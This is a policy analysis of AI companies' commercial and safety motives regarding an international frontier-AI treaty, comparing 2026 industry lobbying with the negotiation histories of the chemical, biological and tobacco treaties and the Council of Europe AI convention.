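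Companies can support an international agreement without wanting strict rules. *Market responses to global governance* argues that companies can profit from a climate agreement that keeps lenient domestic rules in place. Its main example is the European carbon market, which gave major companies free permits between 2005 and 2008. An AI developer might likewise welcome a treaty that required only a published safety plan, because legislators could cite the treaty as a reason not to demand more.

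### What a company can lose

A limit on training most harms a company that expects to win the AI race. A company that is behind may also object, because a freeze could keep it behind. Both would probably accept requirements for testing and incident reports more readily than a cap on computing power.

Inspectors could also expose trade secrets if they needed a developer's records, or access to its model, to confirm that it had kept to a training limit. Developers already worry about distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. A company with this concern would probably prefer tests run by its own government to inspections by foreign officials.

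Chip companies such as Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, would lose customers if a treaty limited large data centres or denied chips to countries that refused to join. Even a ban on chip sales to China alone would end Nvidia's licensed sales there, which include the H200 processor, according to VOA. Nvidia could more easily accept duties that fall on the developers who buy its chips.

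Open-weight models are especially hard to regulate after release because anyone can download and modify their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it or change its safeguards, but a company that has published the weights can't do either. Companies that publish or rely on open-weight models will therefore probably accept a duty to test before release more readily than a duty to recall a dangerous model.

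| Motive | Terms the company should want | Terms it should resist |
|---|---|---|
| One rule in place of many | A standard that overrides local laws | A minimum that states or countries can exceed |
| Higher costs for competitors | Strict duties that it already meets | Exemptions for those competitors |
| Assurance that others will slow down | Verified limits on all leading developers | Limits on American companies alone |
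| Clearer liability | A list of required tests, with legal protection for passing | Broad duties that courts interpret later |
| Keeping a lead | Testing and reporting | A cap on training |
| Protecting trade secrets | Tests by its own government | Foreign inspection |
| Selling chips | Duties on developers | Limits on hardware or exports |
| Publishing open models | Tests before release | A duty to recall models |

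Most companies have several of these motives. A developer may sincerely fear losing control of AI and also want to stay ahead of its competitors, so its public position can fit more than one row.

### What companies asked for in 2026

On 17 June, the heads of several AI companies joined G7 leaders for a private lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition that excluded China. *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition* (The Indian Express) attributes that proposal only to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "an international forum for discussion" that would set globally accepted standards for testing. Both accounts rely partly on anonymous sources, so it isn't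 certain that the three wanted the same arrangement. The lunch produced no binding outcome (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

Amodei's proposal included trade in chips and critical components among members. That fits a wish to keep a lead better than a wish for assurance, which would require Chinese developers to slow down too. But in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, he gave another reason for keeping chips from China. He wrote that his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and gain permanent military superiority. A company concerned only with profit and one concerned only with this danger could both support the same export controls.

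In the same post, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models. He wrote that testing would have to be global to work, so it would have to include China. He thought this might be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-designed biological weapons. Anthropic therefore wants to include China in the testing system while keeping it out of the chip trade.

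OpenAI has publicly focused on national rules. A spokesperson told Axios in July that the United States needed "a coherent national framework" for evaluating new models quickly, and in September, Reuters reported, the company called for mandatory national safety rules. Such rules would replace varying state requirements. But unless they covered every model sold in the country, foreign developers would not have the same duties, so national rules offer less assurance than a treaty.

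AI company employees came closer to asking for an international arrangement. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of them published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems increasingly carry out AI research themselves. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

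The statement is good evidence that many people inside these companies want assurance. It attributes the lack of restraint to competitive pressure on every company and country. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the companies want a neutral, government-backed body to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. But the signatories did not ask for a slowdown in July, or for any particular law or treaty. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of them wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

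Signatories were also unevenly spread across companies. A first-day copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About three-quarters worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies that endorsed the statement. Because the companies differ in size, these counts don't show how common support was within each one.

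Four days earlier, another group of companies had asked Washington for nearly the opposite. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter, urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. The letter acknowledges that developers can't control these models after release, but argues that wide access helps researchers find flaws and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had been considering action against open models after the release of Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese model that came close to the performance of leading American models.

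Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. The letter suits Nvidia commercially because every organisation that runs its own copy of an open model needs chips. It also suits companies that build products on models they didn't train. Twenty-five companies and groups signed at first, and more than 270 had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list.

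Google's and OpenAI's decisions to sign are harder to explain by commercial interest. At the launch, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that they and Anthropic, the three leading sellers of closed models, would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI has released an open model of its own, and both companies may also have wanted to avoid looking hostile to the many businesses that use open models.

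OpenAI supported tools for slowing frontier AI development and a letter against restricting open models in the same week. A binding agreement would make it harder to support both, because an agreement to pace the most advanced AI would have to specify whether a company could publish a frontier model's weights, which neither the letter nor the statement does.

Meta has publicly opposed slowing AI development for most of 2026. In November, The Brussels Times listed the heads of Meta and Nvidia among those who wanted to continue at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed one in September. But on 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people could hardly control AI that improved itself without limits. He called on the whole industry to leave its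 "default path", as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reported.

Wang did not say whether Meta itself was on that path, according to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*. In a later post he cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model, its part in the White House accord, and a proposal from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg wants all developers to devote most of their computing power to serving customers instead of AI that improves itself. This would probably be easier for Meta than for Anthropic or OpenAI, because Meta already has billions of users to serve. Wang's essay is a sign of concern near the top of Meta, but these changes are voluntary. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development by law.

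Chinese developers that publish their models' weights would have the same commercial reason as Meta to oppose limits on open release. They would also have reason to resist a treaty that made American chip controls permanent, and perhaps to welcome one that relaxed those controls in return for testing.

### Spending on the 2026 midterm elections

Companies and their executives also spent heavily on the elections that will decide who votes on these rules. The two largest AI networks took opposite sides:

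| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal rules in place of state laws |
| Major donors | Anthropic | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman |
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which noted that two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled. Before the election, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the Public First network. Meta separately set up a political committee, partly to counter state regulation.

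Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that it changed more results. In the best-known contest between the two networks, a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE bill. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Public First did help elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, to the House.

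The networks mostly avoided close contests between the parties. They had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into competitive general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The Intercept linked the retreat from competitive races to public distrust of data centres and AI.

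OpenAI's staff also constrained its president, Brockman. He had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but dropped the second donation after employees objected to the campaign against Bores. A developer that can't easily replace its researchers has to take their views seriously, so statements such as "Pacing the Frontier" have some influence even though they aren't binding.

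The money was meant to influence domestic rules, so it is only indirect evidence about a treaty. But the Senate's voting rules make both laws and treaties easier to block than to pass, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted after the election. Access to senators can also help a network weaken a bill or treaty it can't block. However, a network can't rely on the politicians it supported. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulation.

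### Whether large developers want rules to shut out smaller ones

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say that scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to protect themselves from competition. The concern is reasonable, because a testing programme that cost $5 million a year would take 5 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned $100 million, but only 0.05 per cent if it earned $10 billion.

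Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies, as New York's legislature did when it limited the RAISE bill to developers with more than $100 million in revenue. Anthropic has asked for such exemptions. According to 404 Media, Amodei said the company did not support SB 53, California's frontier AI law, until the bill exempted all but the largest developers. In July he again said that less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, should be exempt from testing.

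This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge. A company that wanted testing costs to drive out start-ups would oppose the exemptions, because they remove the disadvantage it hoped to create. Kennard's model also suggests that exemptions can lead to weaker regulation, because a company has less reason to lobby for a rule that no longer burdens its competitors.

But exempting small companies doesn't protect the competitors that worry large developers most. Kimi K3 alarmed Silicon Valley because it was nearly as capable as the leading American models and much cheaper. Under the system Amodei proposes, a start-up that built a model that capable would have to pass the same tests as Anthropic. This makes sense for safety, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. The rule would still favour companies that already had testing teams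 and lawyers.

The charge is stronger against measures that burden only competitors. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop large-scale distillation, and both would protect its market position whether or not they made anyone safer. By contrast, the Massachusetts bill it supported would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and regular outside tests. Amodei also opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, although he acknowledges that the ban would shield American developers from competition.

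Governments could pay for the tests, which would reduce their effect on competition without weakening them. A public testing body could examine any sufficiently capable model free of charge and give every developer the same deadline for results. A new competitor would face the same safety standard as the largest companies without first having to build a testing department.

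## Whether bringing industry into negotiations early helps

The case for including AI developers early in treaty talks is that companies are less likely to fight a text they helped write. Their engineers may suggest a workable rule that diplomats hadn't thought of, and managers who have been through a trial inspection may worry less about real ones. A company that has publicly argued for a clause would find it awkward to campaign against the treaty that contains it.

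The same access gives companies a chance to weaken or delay the text. Suppose a draft requires independent testers to examine every frontier model before release. Developers might persuade negotiators to have testers work on the company's own computers, so that no copy of the model leaves the building. That would reduce opposition to the treaty and keep the test about as strict. Developers might instead persuade negotiators to let each company choose its own testers, which would also reduce opposition but make the test much less meaningful. Both versions might pass the Senate by the same margin, so a ratification vote can't show whether companies weakened the test.

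Comparing drafts from before and after companies joined the negotiations can help show whether including them helped. If it did, companies should drop their objections after changes to procedures, while the agreement's duties stay much the same. If including them weakened the agreement, the duties should shrink or start later. A long delay that produced no new support would suggest that companies were stalling. If companies changed their minds for reasons outside the talks, including them may have made little difference.

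Companies also tend to take an interest when a treaty already looks likely, so industry involvement in negotiations and ratification could be correlated even if neither caused the other.

Negotiators gave industry very different roles in talks on chemical weapons, biological weapons and tobacco:

| Talks | Industry's role | What changed in the text | Approval | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, signed 1993 | Detailed advice and trial inspections from the late 1980s | Protection for trade secrets | 193 members, including the United States | High |
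| Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, 1995–2001 | Consultation, while the main US drug association opposed inspections | Limits on what inspectors could see | Never adopted | None |
| Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted 2003 | A hearing before the talks, but no formal part in them | A duty to protect policy from the industry | More than 180 members, without the United States | Mixed |

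### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Its inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because some common industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. Companies took little interest in the talks at first. They got involved when negotiations sped up after 1986 and a treaty suddenly seemed achievable, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide that the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) produced in 1990, during the talks.

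The chemical industry became involved in negotiations over the Chemical Weapons Convention after governments had settled much of the treaty's purpose, but early enough to influence the inspection rules. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the intrusive inspections that Western countries had long demanded, and negotiators agreed on most of the treaty's scope. They then gave more attention to how inspectors would check civilian factories. That October the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 90 per cent of American chemical manufacturing, endorsed the treaty. It urged the US government to protect companies' confidential information and opposed any expansion of the planned routine checks.

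Negotiators decided in 1988 to test the draft procedures. Many countries, from both sides of the Cold War, ran trial inspections and reported the results in Geneva the next year. In September 1989, 66 states met representatives of the world's chemical companies in Canberra. The United States and Australia had first proposed it as a conference on trade in weapons ingredients, but many developing countries objected to export controls, so the organisers changed the theme to support for the treaty.

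At Canberra, representatives of 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers pledged to help achieve a ban on chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Major producers had disagreed about inspections, and the pledge followed months of private talks among the American, European, Japanese and Australian industries.

The clearest change to the text was an annex on confidential information, which negotiators added in 1989. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2008 paper by the International Council of Chemical Associations, confirms that the industry contributed to it. The annex governs how inspectors handle a company's secrets, but it doesn't exempt factories from inspection. This is consistent with the view that involving industry early helps. But not every workable rule came from companies. Sweden proposed grading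 chemicals by risk, with different checks for each category, before the industry took much part.

Companies may have kept routine inspections narrower than some governments wanted. In 1989 West Germany and Britain proposed extra checks on plants that could make weapons but fell outside the planned rules, and the discussions were inconclusive. The final treaty does let inspectors visit plants that make organic chemicals not on its lists, and it lets a member request a challenge inspection, a rapid check on a suspected violation. But in 2008 the International Council of Chemical Associations still described routine inspections as a way to build confidence rather than detect violations, and it opposed making them more intensive. The industry's support seems to have come with a limit on routine inspections, though a fairly high one.

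### The Senate vote of 1997

In September 1996, the Clinton administration postponed a Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention because the treaty didn't have enough support. The American chemical industry had by then backed the treaty for almost nine years, so its support was not enough by itself. On 24 April 1997, the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* (1997). That was seven votes more than the treaty needed, and it entered into force five days later.

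Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention claimed to be defending American business. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Jesse Helms, held a hearing on the regulations, inspections and industrial espionage that companies might suffer under the treaty, and its witnesses included the president of the United States Business and Industrial Council (the committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*). But many of the companies most likely to be inspected disagreed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC* puts the number likely to face routine inspections at about 140, and quotes the Chemical Manufacturers Association as saying "we helped write the provisions".

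Remillard (1997) reported in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* that, according to the association's president, senators acted surprised whenever he tried to persuade them to support the treaty. This surprise helped the treaty's supporters. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, one senator found it odd that people outside the industry were raising concerns on its behalf when the industry had helped develop the treaty and wanted it approved.

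Early inclusion was probably one reason the chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*, a 1996 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the Chemical Manufacturers Association backed ratification unconditionally because the industry had taken part closely enough to protect its interests. But companies also had reasons to support the treaty that didn't depend on whether they had helped draft it. The treaty bans its members from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that American companies would lose $600 million of business a year if the United States stayed out, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997).

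Chemical companies also wanted to repair their reputation. In the 1960s the American industry had lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, an earlier treaty on the use of chemical weapons. Public anger then grew over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and over the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. By 1990 Occidental Chemical was refusing to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas. This case fits O'Brien and Gowan's general warning that it can be hard to tell whether an agreement changes behaviour or merely reflects earlier changes.

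Senators wanted concessions of their own. Months of negotiation produced 33 proposed conditions, and everyone involved supported 28 of them, according to another speech in the Congressional Record. Clinton (1997) announced in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* that one agreement required warrants for involuntary searches of American businesses. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, declared his support only on the night of the vote, after Clinton promised that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if vital national interests required it.

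Winzoski, in *The effects of American scientific communities and industry* (2007), studied four decades of scientific and industrial publications and interviewed people who had worked on the policy. She concluded that the chemical industry had contributed tremendously to the success of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban two years after it approved the convention makes this more plausible. Clinton was president for both votes, the Joint Chiefs supported both treaties, and Helms opposed both, but no large industry told Republicans that the test ban was good for business. The treaties also differed in other ways, including how much each limited American weapons, so the comparison can't show how many votes the industry won for the convention. Swaying eight senators would have been enough to decide the result.

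### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no formal inspection system, and Wasil and colleagues note that it failed to detect a secret Soviet programme. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement to check compliance. A group of experts had already studied whether such checks were feasible and concluded that useful measures existed, according to a 2001 article from the Arms Control Association.

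Early contact with industry can evidently do harm if officials organise it badly. In February 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate arrangement between the United States, Britain and Russia. The State Department coordinated the visit poorly, and American drug companies became warier of foreign inspectors.

In July 1998 the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main American drug association, opposed on-site inspections. In a position paper, it warned of lost trade secrets, damaged reputations and extra regulatory costs that would make medicines more expensive, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*. Yet a year earlier PhRMA had asked the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also includes inspections.

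The most likely explanation is that biological inspections threatened something more valuable, since an inspector who left with a sample might be taking the product itself. Woollett, a PhRMA official writing with arms control scientists, quoted a congressional bill from November 1999 which said that one strain of bacteria could represent a large proportion of a company's investment. The bill proposed trial visits to companies during and after the negotiations, but by then the talks had been going on for more than four years.

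Industry influenced the draft, although it never supported the treaty the way chemical companies had. It pressed for "managed access", which lets a site limit what inspectors see. This weakened the proposed inspections and gave American officials another reason to doubt that inspections would catch violators. The concession to industry therefore reduced the treaty's depth and may have made approval less likely.

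On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Few other governments had expected Washington to reject both the document and the form of the negotiations (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*). The other governments decided not to finish an agreement without the United States (Rissanen, *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*, 2001). The negotiating group broke up on 18 August, unable to agree even on a final report (Acronym Institute, 2001).

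Winzoski concluded that the drug companies played a minor role in the decision. The protocol might have failed even with their strong support. The Defense Department and the CIA had their own reasons to object, because inspections could expose secret research on defences against biological weapons. Other governments' demands might also have ended the talks. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran wanted members to abolish export controls on biological materials, and Russia wanted to narrow the treaty's scope by defining the types and quantities of germs it banned.

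Three years after the rejection, a group of industry experts drew up plans for trial inspections of biological sites. One of them, Will Carpenter, had represented American chemical companies during the trials and negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the American think tank CSIS (2004). Similar trials in the mid-1990s could have shown negotiators whether inspectors could do useful work without seeing a company's secrets.

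### Tobacco

Governments gave the tobacco industry no formal part in negotiating the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. In July 2000 a committee of experts reported that tobacco companies had tried for years to undermine the organisation's work. The companies were able to testify at public hearings that October, just before the talks began. Governments adopted the treaty in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005.

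The treaty's Article 5.3 requires members to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under guidelines members adopted in 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, and then openly. The article governs what members do after joining, so it can't explain how the treaty came about.

Governments also did not shut the industry out completely. China's delegation included officials from its state tobacco monopoly, and Japan's government was a major shareholder in Japan Tobacco. Excluding companies from negotiations has less effect when the governments taking part own all or part of them.

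The treaty requires health warnings to cover at least 30 per cent of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet within three years of a country joining. Members must also ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years, unless their constitution prevents it. The tax provisions are much looser and let each government set its own policy. A 2019 study of cigarette consumption in 71 countries by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that the rate of global decline did not change significantly after the treaty was adopted. This may be partly because members differ greatly in how fully they carry out the treaty.

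More than 180 parties have joined the treaty. The United States signed it in 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate. Switzerland and Indonesia, which both have important tobacco industries, also stayed outside for many years. Keeping companies out of the talks evidently didn't prevent wide membership. But the industry is strong in several of the countries that haven't joined, and companies excluded from the talks can still lobby at home.

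### How much the cases prove

The evidence doesn't support the view that the chemical treaty succeeded, and the biological protocol failed, because only the first included industry. Drug companies did influence the biological text, and weakened it. The chemical treaty also had other advantages: it imposed a trade penalty on countries that didn't join, the Soviet Union had changed its position on inspections, and the US armed forces weren't defending chemical weapons. Colin Powell, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said during the Senate debate that the treaty affected no Defense Department programme.

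PhRMA's two positions are more revealing because they came from the same organisation. It supported inspections when they mainly concerned chemicals, but opposed them a year later when they concerned its members' most valuable biological material. Different access to the talks may explain part of the change, but what companies stood to lose probably explains more.

Statistical research bears only indirectly on this question. In 2004 the sociologist J. Timmons Roberts and colleagues compared 192 countries by how many of 22 environmental treaties they had ratified. A narrow range of exports, which the researchers took as a sign of a weak position in the world economy, explained nearly six-tenths of countries' tendency to ratify. Membership in international environmental groups didn't help explain it. But the study measured how active such groups were in each country, not whether governments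 admitted them to negotiations, and it didn't test the effect of business access.

A better study could compare countries whose delegations included company representatives with similar countries whose delegations did not, during the same talks. It would have to record each government's position before the talks began, since a government that already favours an industry is more likely to put its representatives on the delegation. It would also have to score how much the treaty's text requires, because otherwise a treaty that companies had weakened until it required almost nothing would count as a success.

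### Weighing approval against depth

A simple calculation shows when a concession is worth making. The numbers here are only an illustration. Each text has a value if governments approve it and is worth nothing if they don't:

| Text | Value if approved | Chance of approval | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Negotiated with industry | 4 | 70% | 2.8 |
| Diluted | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

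The negotiated text has 60 per cent less value than the strict one but is three and a half times as likely to be ratified, so its expected value is higher. Diluting the text further halves the remaining value and raises the chance of ratification by less than a third. A negotiator who looked only at that chance would choose the diluted text, even though it has the lowest expected value of the three.

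The best concessions weaken a text very little. If the annex on confidential information lowered the value of a strict text from 10 to 9 and raised its chance of approval from 20 to 50 per cent, the expected value would rise from 2 to 4.5. Managed access in the biological talks was at the other extreme, because it weakened the text a lot without making approval more likely. If a concession cuts the value of a text from 10 to 4 and its chance of approval stays at 20 per cent, the expected value falls from 2 to 0.8.

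The ranking also depends on whether governments can try again after a failure. If they could try a second time with the same text and the same odds, the strict text would have a 36 per cent chance of passing at least once and an expected value of 3.6. The negotiated text would have a 91 per cent chance and an expected value of 3.64, so the advantage of compromise would almost disappear. Anyone who thinks there will be only one chance to regulate frontier AI should therefore be more willing to compromise than someone who expects several. But a compromise that governments can tighten later, as they did with the ozone treaty, is worth more than its first text alone.

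Nobody can know these percentages in advance, and companies have an interest in exaggerating how badly a strict text would do. Negotiators can test such claims by asking a company which change would win its public support, and by refusing to make that change until the company commits to that support.

### Which case AI resembles

Chemical companies could support a ban on chemical weapons without losing many sales, because almost everything they made stayed legal. A frontier developer is in the same position only if the treaty regulates procedures, such as testing before release and reporting serious incidents. These would add costs and delays, but developers could keep selling their models. Trial tests and a confidentiality annex might well win over companies that object mainly to uncertainty or losing secrets.

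A cap on training, however, would limit the main product of companies whose investors expect each model to be more capable than the last. No amount of consultation would remove that conflict. On this issue developers look more like cigarette makers, who stood to lose sales if the tobacco treaty worked, although many people at AI companies, in partial contrast, have said publicly that they want the means to slow down.

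Inspections that examine a model itself resemble the biological case. A model's weights are a file, and a thief who copied them would have much of what the developer paid to create, as with a valuable strain of bacteria. Developers could fairly object to letting foreign inspectors take a copy. They would have less reason to object if inspectors ran agreed tests on the company's own machines and left with only the results. Trials could help establish whether such tests are good enough before governments commit to a text.

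Another problem AI shares with the biological protocol is that a treaty could win over every developer and still fail because the Pentagon or the Chinese army opposed inspections.

The tobacco treaty and the landmine ban can do good without the United States, but a frontier AI treaty would do far less without it. Excluding American developers so completely that they persuaded the Senate to reject the treaty could therefore do more harm than excluding the tobacco industry did.

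### Inclusion, exclusion or advice

Negotiators would have trouble writing a sound AI treaty without developers' help. The companies know how they train their models, what records they keep and what a tester might miss. Governments could hire more experts of their own, but those experts would still need access to company systems. UNIDIR's guide gave a political reason to involve industry, suggesting that dialogue with the chemical industry could remove possible sources of opposition in advance and make it easier for parliaments to adopt the chemical weapons treaty.

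The argument for excluding companies is that their knowledge also gives them power. If a developer says a test would take a year, officials may have no way to check. Companies that help write a rule can design it around what they already do, so that it requires little change, or around what their smaller competitors can't do. They can also treat the agreed text as a permanent limit and resist attempts to strengthen it. And people who will bear the risks of AI may not trust a treaty written with the companies that create those risks. Members of the tobacco convention accepted this kind of argument because they saw the industry's interests as irreconcilable with public health.

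A third approach is to take technical advice from developers without giving them a say over the treaty's aims. Governments would first decide which dangers the treaty must address, who may stop a release and when the duties begin. They would then ask developers how to carry out these decisions without exposing trade secrets or wasting time. The chemical talks came closest to this model, partly by accident, because companies joined after governments had agreed on most of the treaty's scope. This approach looks like the best starting point for AI, though one successful treaty is weak evidence for it.

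The difficulty is that technical details can decide how much a treaty achieves. Negotiators on the biological protocol considered two voting rules for inspections. One allowed an inspection only if three-quarters of the votes favoured it, and the other allowed it unless three-quarters opposed it. On a council of 40 states that all vote, 11 could block an inspection under the first rule, but it would take 30 under the second. Similarly, raising the computing threshold in an AI treaty from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations would exempt every model in between from the rules.

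Governments should decide voting rules, thresholds, exemptions and starting dates themselves, even when they ask companies for evidence about them. They could publish each company's proposals so that competitors and independent researchers can challenge them. Several rival developers should take part, because a company that relies on open-weight models will notice different problems from one that sells access to a closed model. A fixed deadline would limit delays.

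Trial inspections would give negotiators better evidence than company predictions. Developers and testers could run the draft procedure on a few existing models and record how long it took, what secrets it exposed and which planted faults it missed. The voluntary pre-release tests that Trump has asked developers to accept could supply some of this evidence, if the companies and agencies agreed to share it. Trials should also cover at least one system that the armed forces use. Defence officials could then raise objections while negotiators still had time to deal with them, rather than on the third day of the final session, as happened with the biological protocol.

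## What broad agreement cost the Council of Europe AI convention

Governments have taken one binding AI treaty from a first study to signature, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU countries belong to it. The treaty's negotiators repeatedly accepted weaker duties so that more countries would join. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan signed, but by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it.

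The Council keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential, so much of what outsiders know comes from Hoxtell's (2025) *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study based on seven interviews. The interviewees included a government negotiator, a European Commission official, and one representative each from civil society and industry. Several describe the main disputes, but on smaller points the study sometimes relies on one person's memory.

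### From a feasibility study to a treaty

In September 2019 the Council set up a preparatory committee to study whether AI needed a treaty. Only member states could make decisions, but the United States, the EU, companies and civil society groups could speak and submit papers. In December 2020, before states began negotiating the text, the committee recommended a binding "framework convention", which sets out broad principles and leaves each state to decide how to apply them. It reasoned that detailed duties might be premature, that rigid rules might hold back innovation, and that states would be more willing to join a broad convention.

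A binding treaty had broad support among the more than 200 participants in a consultation in spring 2021. They disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly and how strong its monitoring should be. Some respondents, mostly from companies and technical bodies, worried that rigid rules would stifle innovation, and others thought voluntary self-regulation could replace binding rules. The committee published its outline of a treaty that December.

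A new committee took over in 2022 to negotiate the text and held its first full meeting in April. The European Commission, which negotiated for all 27 EU countries, wasn't ready because the EU was still writing its AI Act and the Commission didn't want a treaty that conflicted with it. According to Hoxtell, Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until the EU's governments gave them a formal mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations started only in spring 2023 and finished in March 2024, so the wait took up roughly half of the committee's two years.

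All 46 members had a vote. Eleven other states took part as observers, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The United States dominated the talks along with the Commission, despite having no vote, because the members wanted its signature and it could refuse to sign.

Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry attended the full meetings, but governments kept them out of the group that wrote the text. Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* attributes this to a request from Washington. Hoxtell assigns responsibility more widely, reporting that the Commission at first wanted an open process but gave way after Britain and some EU governments sided with the United States. Officials argued that a closed group would work faster and stop leaks. Outside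 groups received drafts but had little time to comment on them.

The Council's ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day.

### Why Washington wanted companies left out

The Biden administration wanted a treaty because it hoped democracies would agree on how governments should and shouldn't use AI, which would also set them apart from China. But Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators therefore said they could accept binding rules for public authorities and for companies working on their behalf, but not for other companies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported them.

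The US administration had no legal power to carry out a stricter text, so it had a small "win-set", Putnam's term for the range of agreements a government can get approved at home. Javadi writes that without a flexible clause on companies, the United States might have left the talks.

Negotiators considered an EU model, in which the treaty would cover companies unless a government exempted them, and an American model, in which it would cover them only if a government chose to include them. Both models let a government spare its companies, so the legal difference was smaller than the argument over it suggests. The main difference was political, because the EU's model would have required the United States to announce that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. The default may still have mattered, since some governments would probably have accepted one that they would never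 have chosen.

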